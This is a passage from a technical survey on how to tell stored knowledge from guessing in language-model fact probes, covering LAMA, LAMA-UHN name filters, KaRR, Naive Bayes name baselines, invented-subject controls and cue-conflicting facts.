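| Hand-written | 37.1% | 32.4% | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| Mined and paraphrased | 38.1% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt (tuned) | 43.9% | 33.4% | 20.6% | 24.7% |
| OptiPrompt (tuned) | 49.7% | 34.1% | 23.1% | 25.7% |

Accuracy rose on the balanced set and fell on LAMA, where the four kinds of prompt ended up within about three points of one another. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern with the hand-written templates, but its accuracy on LAMA fell less, from 51.9% to 48.4%.

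The gains on WIKI-UNI suggest that the favourite answers had been masking some stored facts. Individual answers from LAMA also suggest this. For example, when asked who developed Digital Negative, an image format, BERT correctly changed its answer from Intel to Adobe. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models have the potential to serve as stores of facts, which Cao and colleagues had doubted.

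They attribute the losses on LAMA to the removal of lucky guesses, and report that up to about 90% of the lost answers were ones the wording favoured. But a correction that penalises favoured answers will mostly lose those answers, whether the model guessed them or knew them. Suppose naming a Frenchman raises the probability of French, the right answer, from 0.70 to 0.90, and that of Danish from 0.01 to 0.03. Dividing each new probability by the old one favours Danish, even though the name also made French more likely.

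A follow-up experiment has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues removed every question whose gold answer was among those the model favours from the wording alone, and the correction then improved accuracy on LAMA by up to 10.8 points. But the favoured answers were always wrong on the remaining questions, so moving the model away from them was almost bound to help.

They also treat an even spread over the possible answers as the ideal response to a question without a subject. Some languages have far more speakers than others, so an even spread would be a strange response to "His native language is". A preference for common answers becomes a problem when it overrides what the model knows about the subject, or when a tester mistakes it for knowledge.

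### KaRR: comparing a subject with other subjects

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, avoid the unnatural masked sentence by using other real subjects. Their score, KaRR (Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio), combines two ratios. For Shakespeare's occupation, the first compares the probability of "playwright" after "Shakespeare worked as a" with its average probability when the sentence names other people, such as Dante or Thomas Edison. The second keeps Shakespeare and varies the relation, with phrases such as "Shakespeare married a". In symbols,

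KaRR = √( P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) ).

The method estimates each average from a sample of four. It also adds up the probabilities of different names for the same thing, such as "playwright" and "dramatist", and uses several phrasings of the relation. A fact counts as known if its KaRR is above 22, a threshold the researchers chose so that GPT-2 XL's share of known facts would match the judgement of human raters on a sample of 200. Of 10,691 facts from 600 relations, 12.3% counted as known for GPT-2 XL. The highest share was 23.1%, for OPT-175B, the largest of the 20 models.

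A fixed threshold makes it harder for a model to get credit for knowing a fact when the answer is a common one, so a model could know two facts equally well and get credit for only one. Suppose the model is certain of an answer, so that P(o | s, r) = 1. If the answer's average probability for other subjects is 0.01, the first ratio is 100, and the second needs to be only about 5 for KaRR to pass 22. If the average is 0.6, as it might be for French, the first ratio can't exceed 1.7, and the second has to be about 290.

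Dong and colleagues tested whether KaRR would count guesses as knowledge by making up false facts. They took answers that GPT-2 XL favoured when the question had no subject and attached them to subjects for which they were wrong. KaRR counted 1.9% of these false facts as known and, judging by their figures, about 17% of the true ones. The usual check of the model's top answer accepted the same share of both, 3.8%. Averaging the probability of the answer over several prompts accepted none of the false facts, but only 7.5% of the true ones.

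KaRR also matched human ratings of GPT-2 XL more closely than the other methods did. Its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.17 for the top-answer check. However, the raters judged what the model wrote, so they would have credited a lucky guess. KaRR also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

The false facts in this test all used answers that the wording favoured, and none used answers suggested by the subject's name. Comparing the subject with others can't rule out guesses based on the name. Naming Jean Marais makes "French" more likely than naming Thomas Edison does, whether the model has learned about the actor or only associates "Jean" with French names. Dong and colleagues mention Marais as an example of how earlier tests went wrong. They hope to reduce the problem by using several names for each subject,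 which works only if some of the other names don't sound French.

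## Names that give the answer away, and filtered question sets

Removing the subject from a question shows what a model guesses without a name, but not what it guesses from the name. To measure guessing from names, a tester needs a guesser that can read names but knows nothing about the people or things they refer to.

### Guessing from names without a language model

Zhong and colleagues built such a guesser from a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that treats a name as an unordered collection of words. They trained it on the outside Wikidata facts that had given them the 17.3% majority baseline, so it had seen no LAMA facts and no ordinary text. For a name made up of the words w₁, w₂ and so on, the classifier gives each possible answer o the score

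P(o | r) × P(w₁ | o) × P(w₂ | o) × …

and picks the highest. The first factor is the answer prior, estimated from the training facts. Each of the others is the frequency of a word in the names of subjects with that answer. The method adds one to every word count, so that a word it has never seen with an answer doesn't reduce that answer's score to zero.

Suppose 60% of the people in the training facts speak French and 5% speak Italian. If "Giovanni" makes up 0.05% of the words in French speakers' names and 2% of those in Italian speakers' names, the classifier scores French at 0.6 × 0.0005 = 0.0003 and Italian at 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. It answers "Italian", although French speakers are 12 times as common.

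| LAMA relations | Commonest answer | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| One-to-one | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Many-to-one | 23.2% | 28.6% |
| Many-to-many | 11.0% | 21.8% |
| Member of | 2.2% | 59.6% |
| Manufacturer | 8.9% | 62.0% |

The classifier seems to have learned that anything with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, is a "member of" FIFA. It also learned that Chevrolet is the "manufacturer" of the Chevrolet Impala.

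Using these scores as the guess rate g, instead of the majority baseline, lowers the estimated share of facts that BERT-base knows from 66% to 19% for "member of", from 84% to 62% for "manufacturer", and from 17% to 9% over all 41 relations.

A language model could still guess more answers from names than Naive Bayes does, because Naive Bayes can only use words from its training data and can't copy a word from the question. It answered "Honda" for the makers of both the Porsche Cayenne and the SNES-CD, a Nintendo games device. BERT got the Porsche right, but may have just repeated the word. A language model has also been trained on far more names than the classifier, which was trained on about a thousand facts per relation. However, the classifier's training facts came from Wikidata, like LAMA's, so they gave it better information than BERT had about which answers are common in the test.

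### The two filters behind LAMA-UHN

A tester can delete the questions in which a name helps the model guess the answer, instead of estimating how much names help. Poerner and colleagues made LAMA-UHN this way, in two steps.

The first step is a string-match filter, which deletes a fact if the answer appears in the subject's name, ignoring capitalization. For example, it deletes the question about who makes the Apple Watch because the name contains "Apple". The filter removed 12% of all facts, but 81% of those about manufacturers, 75% of those about what something is named after (such as Christmas Island), and 73% of those about which place a law or institution belongs to (such as the Australian Senate).

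The second step, the person-name filter, removes facts that BERT could guess from a person's name. It splits the name at the spaces and tests BERT on each part separately. For Jean Marais and his native language, the prompts are "Jean is a common name in the following language:" and the same sentence with "Marais", each followed by a blank for BERT to fill. If French is among BERT's top three answers to either prompt, the filter deletes the fact. Otherwise, the fact stays, and Poerner and colleagues count a correct answer to the original question as sufficient evidence that BERT knows it.

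Splitting the name makes BERT less likely to use stored facts about the actor. With "Jean Marais" in the prompt, an answer of "French" could come from such a fact, which the filter is not meant to measure.

The filter prompts for a language when the question is about a person's native language or the languages they used, a city when it is about place of birth or death, and a country when it is about nationality. Together, the two steps removed 63% of the facts about languages used, 58% of those about native language and 56% of those about nationality. One deleted fact was that Tommy Nilsson's native language is Swedish. BERT ranked Swedish first for "Nilsson" but not in the top three for "Tommy".

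### What happened to BERT's score

A lower score on the filtered set doesn't by itself show that BERT had been guessing from names. The deleted facts might have been easier for other reasons, perhaps because their subjects were better known. Poerner and colleagues also report results for a version of BERT that doesn't see the names, which provide a useful check on this.

This version replaces the subject's name with a vector for the subject's Wikipedia page. The vectors came from an existing tool, Wikipedia2Vec, which had learned them from the links between pages and the words that go with each page. Poerner and colleagues converted them into a form that BERT could process like its own word vectors, and left BERT itself unchanged. For 6% of the LAMA questions, they had no vector and used the name.

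| Test set | BERT-base with names | BERT-base with page vectors |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| After the string-match filter | 22.3% | 29.2% |
| LAMA-UHN (both filters) | 20.2% | 28.2% |

BERT-base starts at 29.2% here rather than 31.1% because the average includes Google-RE, a smaller and harder part of LAMA about people's birth dates, birthplaces and places of death. The two versions score about the same on the full set. After both filters, the version with names loses nearly a third of its score, while the version with vectors loses less than one point. If the filters had mainly removed easy facts, both scores should have fallen noticeably.

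The results for single relations show where this argument is strong and where it is weaker.

| Relation | Questions, before and after | With names | With page vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 982 → 191 | 85.6% → 31.4% | 41.6% → 42.9% |
| Named after | 645 → 160 | 61.6% → 5.0% | 8.8% → 10.0% |
| Native language | 977 → 415 | 72.2% → 45.8% | 85.8% → 81.9% |
| Languages used | 969 → 361 | 65.0% → 37.7% | 54.0% → 42.9% |
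| Place of birth | 944 → 728 | 21.1% → 9.8% | 26.4% → 20.3% |

These figures imply each version's accuracy on the questions that the filters deleted. For manufacturers, BERT with names got about 99% of the deleted questions right and 31% of the others. With page vectors, it got 41% of the deleted questions right and 43% of the others. So the deleted questions were no easier for a system that couldn't get the answer from the name.

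On native language, BERT got about nine in ten of the deleted questions right with either names or vectors. On the 415 that remained, it scored 46% with names and 82% with vectors. The vectors evidently contained enough information to answer most of these questions, while BERT using names often answered incorrectly when the name didn't suggest the right language.

The results for place of birth and languages used are less clear, because the version with vectors lost six points on one and eleven on the other. One likely reason is that the filter deletes a birthplace only if it is among the first three cities that BERT links to a name. These will tend to be large cities such as Paris, which are also common answers and so easier for any system. The page vectors may also contain traces of people's names. Either way, BERT's reliance on names explains only part of its drop on these relations. Averaged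 over all relations, the person-name filter lowered BERT's score by 2.1 points with names and 1.0 with vectors. The string-match filter lowered it by 6.9 points with names and not at all with vectors, so most of the contrast between the two versions comes from answers that could be copied from the name.

### Known facts that the filters delete

BERT may well have stored the fact that Jean Marais spoke French, but the filter deletes the question anyway. Accuracy on LAMA-UHN therefore estimates what BERT knows about subjects with unhelpful names, which may differ from what it knows about the rest. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people have names that suggest their native language, and that a model knows the native language of 300 of them and of 100 of the other 400. The model knows 40% of the facts, but if it never guesses right, it will score 25% on the filtered set.

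BERT's bias toward certain answers also affects the filter. If BERT tends to put English or French in its top three whatever the name, the filter will delete English and French speakers whose names reveal nothing. A tester can check for this by running the filter prompt with a blank in place of the name and discounting the languages BERT still ranks highly.

The filter also misses some names that give the answer away. BERT ranked Japan first for "Harumi" but not in the top three for "Inoue", a common Japanese surname. Someone with that surname and a first name that BERT doesn't link to Japan would stay in the test set, though a model that knows surnames better could easily guess their nationality.

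LAMA-UHN's filter deleted the names that let BERT guess the answer, so a model with somewhat different associations could still guess from many of the names that are left. KnowBert is a version of BERT with added information about people, places and things. On native-language questions, it scored 73.4% on LAMA, almost the same as BERT-base, and 72.2% on LAMA-UHN, where BERT fell to 45.8%. KnowBert has probably learned more of these facts than BERT, but its small drop doesn't mean that it hardly uses names. When Poerner and colleagues asked for the native languages of their five French-speaking actors, KnowBert answered "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez and "English" for Annick Alane, as BERT did.

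### Cues that the filters leave in

The person-name filter covers only some questions about people. In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) identify five relations where names often suggest the answer: native language, languages used, citizenship, religion, and the country where a place is located. LAMA-UHN applies the filter to the first three. It keeps 467 of the 473 questions about religion, although a name like Abdullah Ahmad Badawi can give away the answer. It also keeps 885 of the 930 questions about countries, where a name can suggest the country without containing it: Noyon sounds French, and Gavrilovo-Posadsky District sounds Russian.

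The string-match filter also misses names that suggest the answer without containing it. It would keep a question about the country of the French Senate, because "French" doesn't contain "France". It keeps all 225 questions about membership, since "FIFA" doesn't occur in "Ghana Football Association". BERT scores 67.1% on these before and after filtering, although word counts alone would score nearly 60%.

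Common answers stay in as well, which is why the majority baseline still beats BERT-base with the hand-written templates on LAMA-UHN. Zhong and colleagues removed them from LAMA by filtering out easy facts, meaning those that at least one of three systems could predict after training on the outside Wikidata facts. The systems were the Naive Bayes classifier and two copies of BERT with some or all of their parameters randomised. Ordinary BERT-base scored 24.3% on the 23,493 hard facts that remained out of 34,039.

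The two filtered sets differ most clearly on native language. One of the randomised networks answered "French" almost every time, so all the French speakers ended up among the easy facts. BERT got 64.4% of the remaining 309 people right, compared with 45.8% on LAMA-UHN. Presumably, BERT could guess many of these people's languages from names that were too rare in the Naive Bayes training data for that model to learn. Removing the most common answer therefore left many name cues in place, and removing telling names had left the common answers, so a test set needs both filters to exclude both kinds of guess.

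### Right answers about facts missing from the training text

Another way to look for guesses is to check whether the fact appears in the model's training text. Zhao and colleagues did this for multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 103 languages. They tested it on a translated version of LAMA in 53 languages, then searched Wikipedia as it was in late 2018, around the time of the model's release. They counted a fact as absent from a language's text if no passage of up to 512 tokens in that language contained both the subject and the object.

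The model got a number of absent facts right, especially in languages with small Wikipedias, such as Afrikaans and Albanian. An obvious explanation is that it had learned them in another language, and Zhao and colleagues set out to find how often this happens. But many of the facts turned out to be easy to guess. They sorted them into three groups:

- In the first group, the subject and the object share part of a word, as in "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega".
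- The second contains the remaining facts from the five relations where names are often telling. One of them is that Go Hyeon-jeong's native language is Korean.
- The third contains everything else, such as the fact that *Crime & Punishment* was first shown on NBC. Zhao and colleagues consider these the likely cases of transfer between languages.

They concluded that transfer does happen but is limited, and that test sets need to exclude facts that a model can deduce so simply.

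The sorting errs in both directions. The second group includes every fact from its five relations, even those the name doesn't reveal, such as Adrian Knox's Australian citizenship. The third group is supposed to hold facts that are hard to guess, but it includes birthplaces, some of which are fairly easy to guess, such as Belgrade for Aleksandar Novaković and Delhi for Surinder Khanna. The true amount of transfer is therefore probably smaller than the third group's size suggests. The search for absent facts also has errors, because it relies on exact spelling and would miss a passage that used a different form of the name.

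Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *BERT-kNN*, selected facts by date instead of by text search. They collected 34,637 facts from Wikipedia pages created between January and May 2020, after BERT's training. BERT-base got 18.8% of them right, compared with 29.1% for the Wikidata part of LAMA. The paper's explanation is that BERT "must resort to guessing" on the new pages.

If so, 18.8% is a guess rate that covers names, common answers and the wording of the question. Using it as g gives k = (0.291 − 0.188) / (1 − 0.188) = 0.13, close to the 12% from the majority baseline. But 18.8% may be too high, because a new page isn't always about a new subject, and BERT may have read about some of these people and places on older pages. The new facts also cover 32 relations, fewer than LAMA does, and their answers may be easier or harder to guess than LAMA's.

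### What newer models infer from names

Models have become much better at recalling facts since BERT, but they still draw conclusions from names. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) studies how to get more varied output from language models. Part of its method was to give a model people's names and ask for their likely ethnic or cultural background. The paper reports that most of the answers agreed well with public information about the names.

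Models also use names when nobody asks them to. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) took the 30 most popular first names from each of 30 countries, based on Facebook data. They told each of five models "My name is" followed by one of the names, then asked for suggestions about food, clothing or traditions. Four were open models, including Llama 3 and a DeepSeek model, and the fifth was GPT-4o-mini. Another language model judged whether the suggestions leaned towards the country the name came from. It agreed with human judges on 91% of a sample of 300.

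Pawar and colleagues also asked every question without a name and subtracted the result, much like a subject-free baseline. They needed this baseline because the models often suggested things from the United States, Türkiye, China or Italy even when users gave no name.

Japanese, Korean and Russian names had strong effects. Some models made fewer suggestions from Switzerland, Canada or Sweden when given a name from that country than when given no name. Names that several countries share mostly favoured one of them. Fabio scored 14.6% for Italy and 1.1% for Switzerland, and Jun scored 19.5% for Japan, 10.1% for China and 2.8% for the Philippines.

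One guess rate for all names will be too low for some groups and too high for others. On a nationality question, a model that guesses from first names might do well on Japanese people and badly on Swiss people, and the difference could look like better knowledge of Japan. A tester can avoid this mistake by estimating the guess rate separately for each country or language.

These results don't give a value for g, because the models were making suggestions rather than answering factual questions. The average effects were modest. For clothing, the share of answers that leaned towards a particular country rose from 0.1% without names to 5% with them. Models would probably rely more on the name if asked directly about someone's nationality, since they can easily suggest a recipe without considering where the user comes from.

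Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, give another reason not to assume such figures hold for other tasks. They compared six ways of conveying a user's background to a model, using seven models and four writing and advice tasks. The cues mostly had similar effects, but they varied enough to change conclusions about which groups a model treats differently. They warn against relying on a single cue such as the user's name.

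### Building a name filter for a newer model

LAMA-UHN reflects the associations of a model from 2018, so a tester with a newer model would do better to build a new filter. The simplest way is to run the filter prompt on the model under test. But a model with broad training data may recognise a person from a surname alone. If it links "Lindgren" with Swedish because its training data covered Astrid Lindgren, the filter will delete the fact because the model has learned it. A list of names by country, like the one Pawar and colleagues used, avoids this problem, but it will miss rare names and doesn't show which associations the model has learned.

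Checking each part of a name separately can also miss the effect of the combination. *Name of Thrones*, a study of how language models rank students by their names, found that Western first names raised the status models gave East and Southeast Asian students. This suggests that the models' rankings depend on the first name and surname together. The tester could therefore try combinations that belong to no known person, which is a step towards using invented subjects. PRISM, Saynova and colleagues' method for sorting single answers, uses stricter filters than LAMA-UHN.

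Labeling the questions with telling names is better than deleting them, whatever the filter, because comparing the two groups helps estimate how often the model guessed. On native language, BERT-base got 92% of the deleted questions right and 46% of the others. If we assume that it knew the same share of facts, k, in both groups and never guessed right when the name was unhelpful, then k is 0.46, and the guess rate for telling names is (0.92 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.85. The second assumption overstates what BERT knew, because "French" is a good guess even for someone whose name gives no hint. With a guess rate of 0.2 for unhelpful names, k falls to about 0.32.

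## Asking about people and places that do not exist

A model can't have stored facts about a person who doesn't exist. If it gives French as the native language of an invented person named Jean Morvallet, it must have got the answer from the name, the wording of the question, or a general preference for French. Invented subjects therefore show how the model under test guesses when all these cues are available. Subject-free questions leave out the name, and the Naive Bayes classifier shows only how well a much simpler system could guess.

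### Pairing each real subject with an invented one

To estimate the guess rate g in this way, the tester:

1. invents a subject of the same type for each real subject in the test set, such as a town for a town;
2. matches the two names in apparent origin and length;
3. searches for the invented name and replaces it if it belongs to anyone or anything real;
4. asks the same questions about the invented subjects, with the same wording and settings;
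5. counts how often the model's answer equals the gold answer of the matched real subject.

Morvallet is invented and has no native language, so the tester scores the model's answer against the native language of a real person paired with him. If that person is Jean Marais and the model answers "French", the guess counts as a hit because it would have been right for Marais. The share of hits estimates g, the rate of correct guesses.

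To see why, write m(o | c) for the probability that the model gives answer o when it knows nothing about the subject and the name carries cues c. For real subjects s with cues c(s) and gold answers o(s),

g = the average of m(o(s) | c(s)) over all real subjects s.

The model's answer about an invented name with the same cues is one random draw from its guesses for that kind of name, so the share of hits equals g on average. This assumes that the model guesses about invented people as it would about real people whose facts it doesn't know.

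The guessing rate g usually comes out too low when the invented names don't match the real names in origin. Suppose a test set has 500 French speakers with French names and 500 Japanese speakers with Japanese names. Without any stored facts, the model picks the language that fits the name 80% of the time and the other language 20% of the time. Matched names give the correct g of 0.8. If the tester pairs the names at random, half of the invented names will have the wrong origin, and the measured g falls to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. For a model with an accuracy of 0.9, this mistake raises k from 0.5 to 0.8. Unmatched names make g too low whenever names point to the right answer more often than to a wrong one.

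More pairs make the estimate of g more precise. With 1,000 pairs and a true g of 0.5, the estimate will usually fall within 0.03 of the true value. For a model that scores 70%, an error of up to 0.03 puts k between 0.36 and 0.43. Using several invented partners for each real subject would narrow that range.

### Making names that carry the same cues

Recombining real names is an easy way to preserve their cues. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) shuffled US voters' first names, middle names and surnames within each racial category, then asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to name the category. On samples of 2,000 voters from each of two states, the model's accuracy was at most half a percentage point lower on the shuffled names than on the real ones. The shuffled names evidently kept nearly all of the racial cue, and the model's accuracy didn't depend on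 recalling individual voters.

A racial category can cover names from many languages, so a tester who asks about native language needs narrower groups, which a classifier can help define. *NameBERT* (2026), for example, predicts nationality from names and has been used to sort them into 12 groups. A tester could keep only pairs in which both names fall into the same group.

If the real name contains the answer, the invented one should too. An invented counterpart to the Apple Watch might be the "Apple Lantern", which would show how often the model copies the company from the name.

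Length matters because a model may treat a name split into many tokens as a rare one. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish language models, compared famous athletes with invented ones whose names were roughly as long. For two of the models, the famous names still averaged 3.2 tokens and the invented ones 3.9. A randomly chosen invented name had more tokens than a randomly chosen famous one 68% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the lengths did not differ. Names of obscure real athletes averaged 4.0 tokens, so the mismatch was mainly with famous people. The gap was smaller for models that split words differently, so testers should count tokens with the tokenizer of the model they are testing.

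No search can prove that an invented name belongs to nobody, but a private person with the same name matters little if the model's training text doesn't describe them. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 terms, events, places and works, such as "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They dropped every name that occurred in Dolma, a collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens that was used to train OLMo-7B, one of the models they tested. The check is less certain for other models, and it would miss different spellings and names given after 2023.

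Each new model also needs its own estimate of the guess rate g. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) cites a comparison in which large language models predicted nationality from names far better than other neural networks did, because of world knowledge from their training. A guess rate measured on BERT will probably be too low for large language models.

### What GPT-2 XL believed about Serok Nuvrome

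Saynova and colleagues used invented subjects in PRISM, their sorting method, to collect answers that a model can't have recalled. For questions about people, they took 1,000 Dungeons & Dragons-style fantasy names from an online generator, and 200 each of German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese names. They also generated towns, bands, companies and titles of publications. Then they removed duplicates and any name that exactly matched an entry in Wikidata.

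The researchers put each question in several wordings and called an answer stable if it was among the model's top three for at least five of them. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, predicted that "Serok Nuvrome" was a citizen of Ukraine in six wordings and that "Balo Windhair" was a citizen of Canada in five. Using their filters, the researchers attributed Ukraine to the name and Canada to the wording, since the model also favoured Canada when the sentence was about "he" or "she". The model also predicted that "Olre Hellspirit" was originally from "Hell".

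Researchers kept 8,352 stable answers that a single type of cue could explain, covering nearly 1,900 invented facts. Consistency across wordings is therefore poor evidence of knowledge on its own. A tester who relied on it would have concluded that GPT-2 XL knew many facts about people and places that don't exist.

Another 1,771 stable answers had no cue that the filters could find. All but five fall into these groups:

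| Question | Unexplained answers | Example or likely cue |
|---|---|---|
| Which country or region a town is the capital of | 938 | Town names that sound as if they come from a particular country |
| Place of birth or citizenship | 790 | "Adolphe Trudeau" and Quebec |
| Country of origin | 23 | Titles containing "Berserk", also the name of a manga, and Japan |
| Field of work | 9 | "Nina Schopenhauer" and philosophy |
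| Where an organisation began | 6 | "Oasis of Prejudice" and London |

The model had no facts about these subjects to recall, unless some were real and the Wikidata check missed them. Nearly all of these answers must therefore come from cues the filters didn't catch. The name filter covered only people, so it couldn't detect a town name that sounded foreign. It also tested only for the city or country a name suggested. GPT-2 XL probably confused Nina Schopenhauer with the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. It linked "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, probably because it confused him with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon.

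The breakdown suggests that both totals count single prompts. If so, among the stable answers with at most one type of cue, the filters found no cue for about one in six. A filtered question set could easily contain the same kinds of undetected cues. An invented-subject baseline is safer here because it counts every hit, whether or not the tester can identify the cause.

Saynova and colleagues didn't pair their made-up names with real subjects, so g can't be calculated from their results. Half of the people had fantasy names, which would be poor matches for the real people in LAMA. A name with a famous surname, such as "Nina Schopenhauer", would be a good match only for someone whose surname also belongs to a well-known philosopher. Otherwise, the surname adds a cue that the real name lacks.

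### When the model notices that a name is unfamiliar

The main objection to this baseline is that a model may recognise that a name is unfamiliar and then answer differently. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found good evidence of such recognition inside Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 about real basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break up a network's internal state into many separate features, and looked for features that were active on only one of the two groups. Some features distinguished known from unknown subjects across all four types. One feature for unknown subjects was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on a film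 called "20 Angry Men". The researchers acknowledge that the labels aren't perfect, since a model could correctly guess two facts about a player it doesn't know.

These features also affect what the model does. Strengthening the unknown feature in the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model made it refuse almost every question, and removing the feature's influence sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the feature also made later attention heads draw less on the name. A model that finds a name unfamiliar may therefore make less use of the cues in it, which would make the baseline too low.

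More recent models show similar behaviour. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, used the internal states of twelve models from four families to separate real Polish names from invented ones. In Gemma-4-12B, adjusting one direction in one layer raised the refusal rate for well-known subjects from 24% to 100%, and lowered it for unknown ones from 73% to zero. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two subjects they knew more about. In 684 pairs, each with one invented subject and one real subject the model knew, the models chose the invented subject once.

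This is less of a problem than it may seem, because g describes how a model answers when it lacks the fact, and many real names are unfamiliar to it too. The unknown subjects in Ferrando and colleagues' experiment, for example, were real. Jung and Gonen compared how often eight models declined to answer questions about invented, rare and common things. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject type, the rates for invented things correlated at 0.755 with those for rare things and only 0.322 with those for common ones. A correlation shows only that the rates rise and fall together, so a model could still decline far more often for invented things than for rare ones.

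The objection is stronger for real subjects that a model recognises without knowing the fact in question. A model's training data may include a lot about Jean Marais but nothing about his native language. The familiar name will make the model more likely to answer, and may lead it to give more weight to "Jean" than it would for Jean Morvallet. Invented names would then understate g. If the model instead infers from Marais's roles in French films that he spoke French, it is using stored information about him, which counts as knowledge here and doesn't belong in g.

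A result from Brzezinka suggests that even obscure real subjects may be imperfect substitutes for invented ones. In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 families, the familiarity score separated real names from invented ones but hardly varied with the popularity of the real subjects. Perhaps these models had learned something about nearly all the real subjects. The invented names may also have differed from the real ones in some superficial way, such as length.

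The main practical difficulty with chat models is that they sometimes refuse to answer, and a refusal can never match a gold answer. In Jung and Gonen's main test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 7.3% of the questions about invented things as if they were real, while Gemma 3 12B answered 73.3%. Telling the model to always give its best guess should help, as long as the questions about real things include the same instruction.

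If refusals remain, the tester can calculate g in two ways. For example, a model might refuse 40% of the questions about invented subjects and match the gold answer on 30%. If it would refuse just as often for real subjects it knows nothing about, g is 0.3. If it would always answer questions about those real subjects, a better estimate is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, assuming that its guesses on the refused questions would have been equally good. For a model with 70% accuracy, k is 0.57 when g is 0.3 and 0.40 when g is 0.5. Asking about very obscure real subjects would show which assumption is more realistic.

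### Stopping the question from identifying the answer

Many real people share a name, so a tester often has to add a clause to identify the right one, which gives the model another cue. If the clause describes a man as a mathematics professor at MIT, the model can guess that he has a doctorate and lives near Boston, even if it learned nothing about him in training.

Li and Shi's NameRank score is the share of language models that recognise a person or thing. They asked 36 models what they knew about each of 4,685 real subjects, and told them to reply "unknown" if they didn't recognise the name. Each question gave the subject's role, affiliation and field, but no specific works or dates. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12, or about four models out of 36.

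The main safeguard is the scoring rule. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, compares each reply with a short factual profile of the subject. It credits the reply only if it contains a specific fact that is true of that subject, hard to guess, and impossible to derive from the clause. Nationality, general field, and an employer that can be inferred from the name do not count. This rule also removes most name cues, but it suits open questions about a person better than a test of one particular fact.

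Li and Shi promise an ablation of the clause, which would normally mean removing or changing it to see whether scores fall. However, the appendix on the ablation contains only an argument from the scoring rule, with no scores for questions without the clause. The nearest measured result comes from 11 pairs of creators and their products. Li and Shi asked about each creator with only a role in the clause, then again with the product named as well. Adding the product's name changed recognition by an average of −0.01. It had seemed to help under an earlier scoring rule, because models got credit for repeating the name. The result is good evidence that repeating the clause no longer raises the score, though it doesn't show how much the role and affiliation contribute.

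Li and Shi also ran 45 invented subjects through the whole procedure, each with a full clause. Invented people and products scored about 0.01. Invented papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title makes the topic easy to guess. The real people listed as authors on GPT-5's system card, who all have the same clause, scored 0.09. Li and Shi describe this as at the floor, but it is several times the score of the invented people. A few models may have recognised some of these authors, or the judge may have given too much credit. When GPT-5.1 judged a sample of the replies about them, it credited none, compared with 7% for Gemini.

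The low score for invented people is also less reassuring than it looks, because a guess about someone who doesn't exist has very little chance of being right and earning credit. A guess about a real researcher, such as the name of a conference where they have published, may well be right. To fix this with the matching procedure, the tester would give an invented researcher the same clause as a real one, then have the judge compare the reply with the real researcher's profile. If the judge gave credit for a reply, the model would have guessed something that counts as hard to guess under the scoring rule.

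## Facts where the cue points to the wrong answer

Invented subjects let a tester estimate how often a model guesses right. A tester can also pick real subjects for whom guessing should fail. For example, a model that guesses from surnames would give Italian as the native language of the French actor Daniel Ceccaldi. Such facts are cue-conflicting, meaning that the true answer differs from the one the cue suggests. A model that always follows the cue gets all of them wrong, so a right answer is strong evidence that the model stored something about the person.

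### What one right answer is worth

If k is the share of facts a model knows and g is its guess rate, the probability that it knew a fact it got right is

k / (k + (1 − k)g).

With k = 0.4, this comes to 0.45 when the names give the answer away (g = 0.8) and 0.97 when they are misleading (g = 0.02).

The tester still needs k and g, and can get them only from a set of questions. At g = 0.02, a model that knew none of 1,000 cue-conflicting facts would get about 20 right by luck.

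A misleading name doesn't guarantee a small g either, because other cues may point to the right answer. Ceccaldi is a flawed example because a model that always says "French", the answer to about 60% of LAMA's native-language questions, gets him right. When Poerner and colleagues gave BERT page vectors in place of names, it answered "French" for all five of their French-speaking actors. Those five answers alone can't show whether the model knew the facts or always said "French". Its 86% score on the whole relation shows that it didn't always say "French", but doesn't rule out a weaker bias toward that answer.

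The Finnish composer Jean Sibelius makes a better test. His first name suggests French and his country suggests Finnish, but his native language was Swedish. A model that answers "Swedish" can't have inferred that from either cue.

### Splitting a test set

*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) points out that immigration and international marriages make names a poorer guide to nationality. People with such histories supply many of the cue-conflicting facts in a test set. To find them, the tester:

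1. asks the model what each name suggests, without asking about the person, using a name filter or matched invented names;
2. labels a fact cue-consistent if the suggested answer is the gold answer, and cue-conflicting if the name clearly suggests something else;
3. puts the remaining facts in a neutral group, including those with names like "Lee", which is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries;
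4. takes out of the conflicting group any fact whose gold answer is the relation's commonest answer or the one the wording favours;
5. asks the original questions and reports accuracy for each group;
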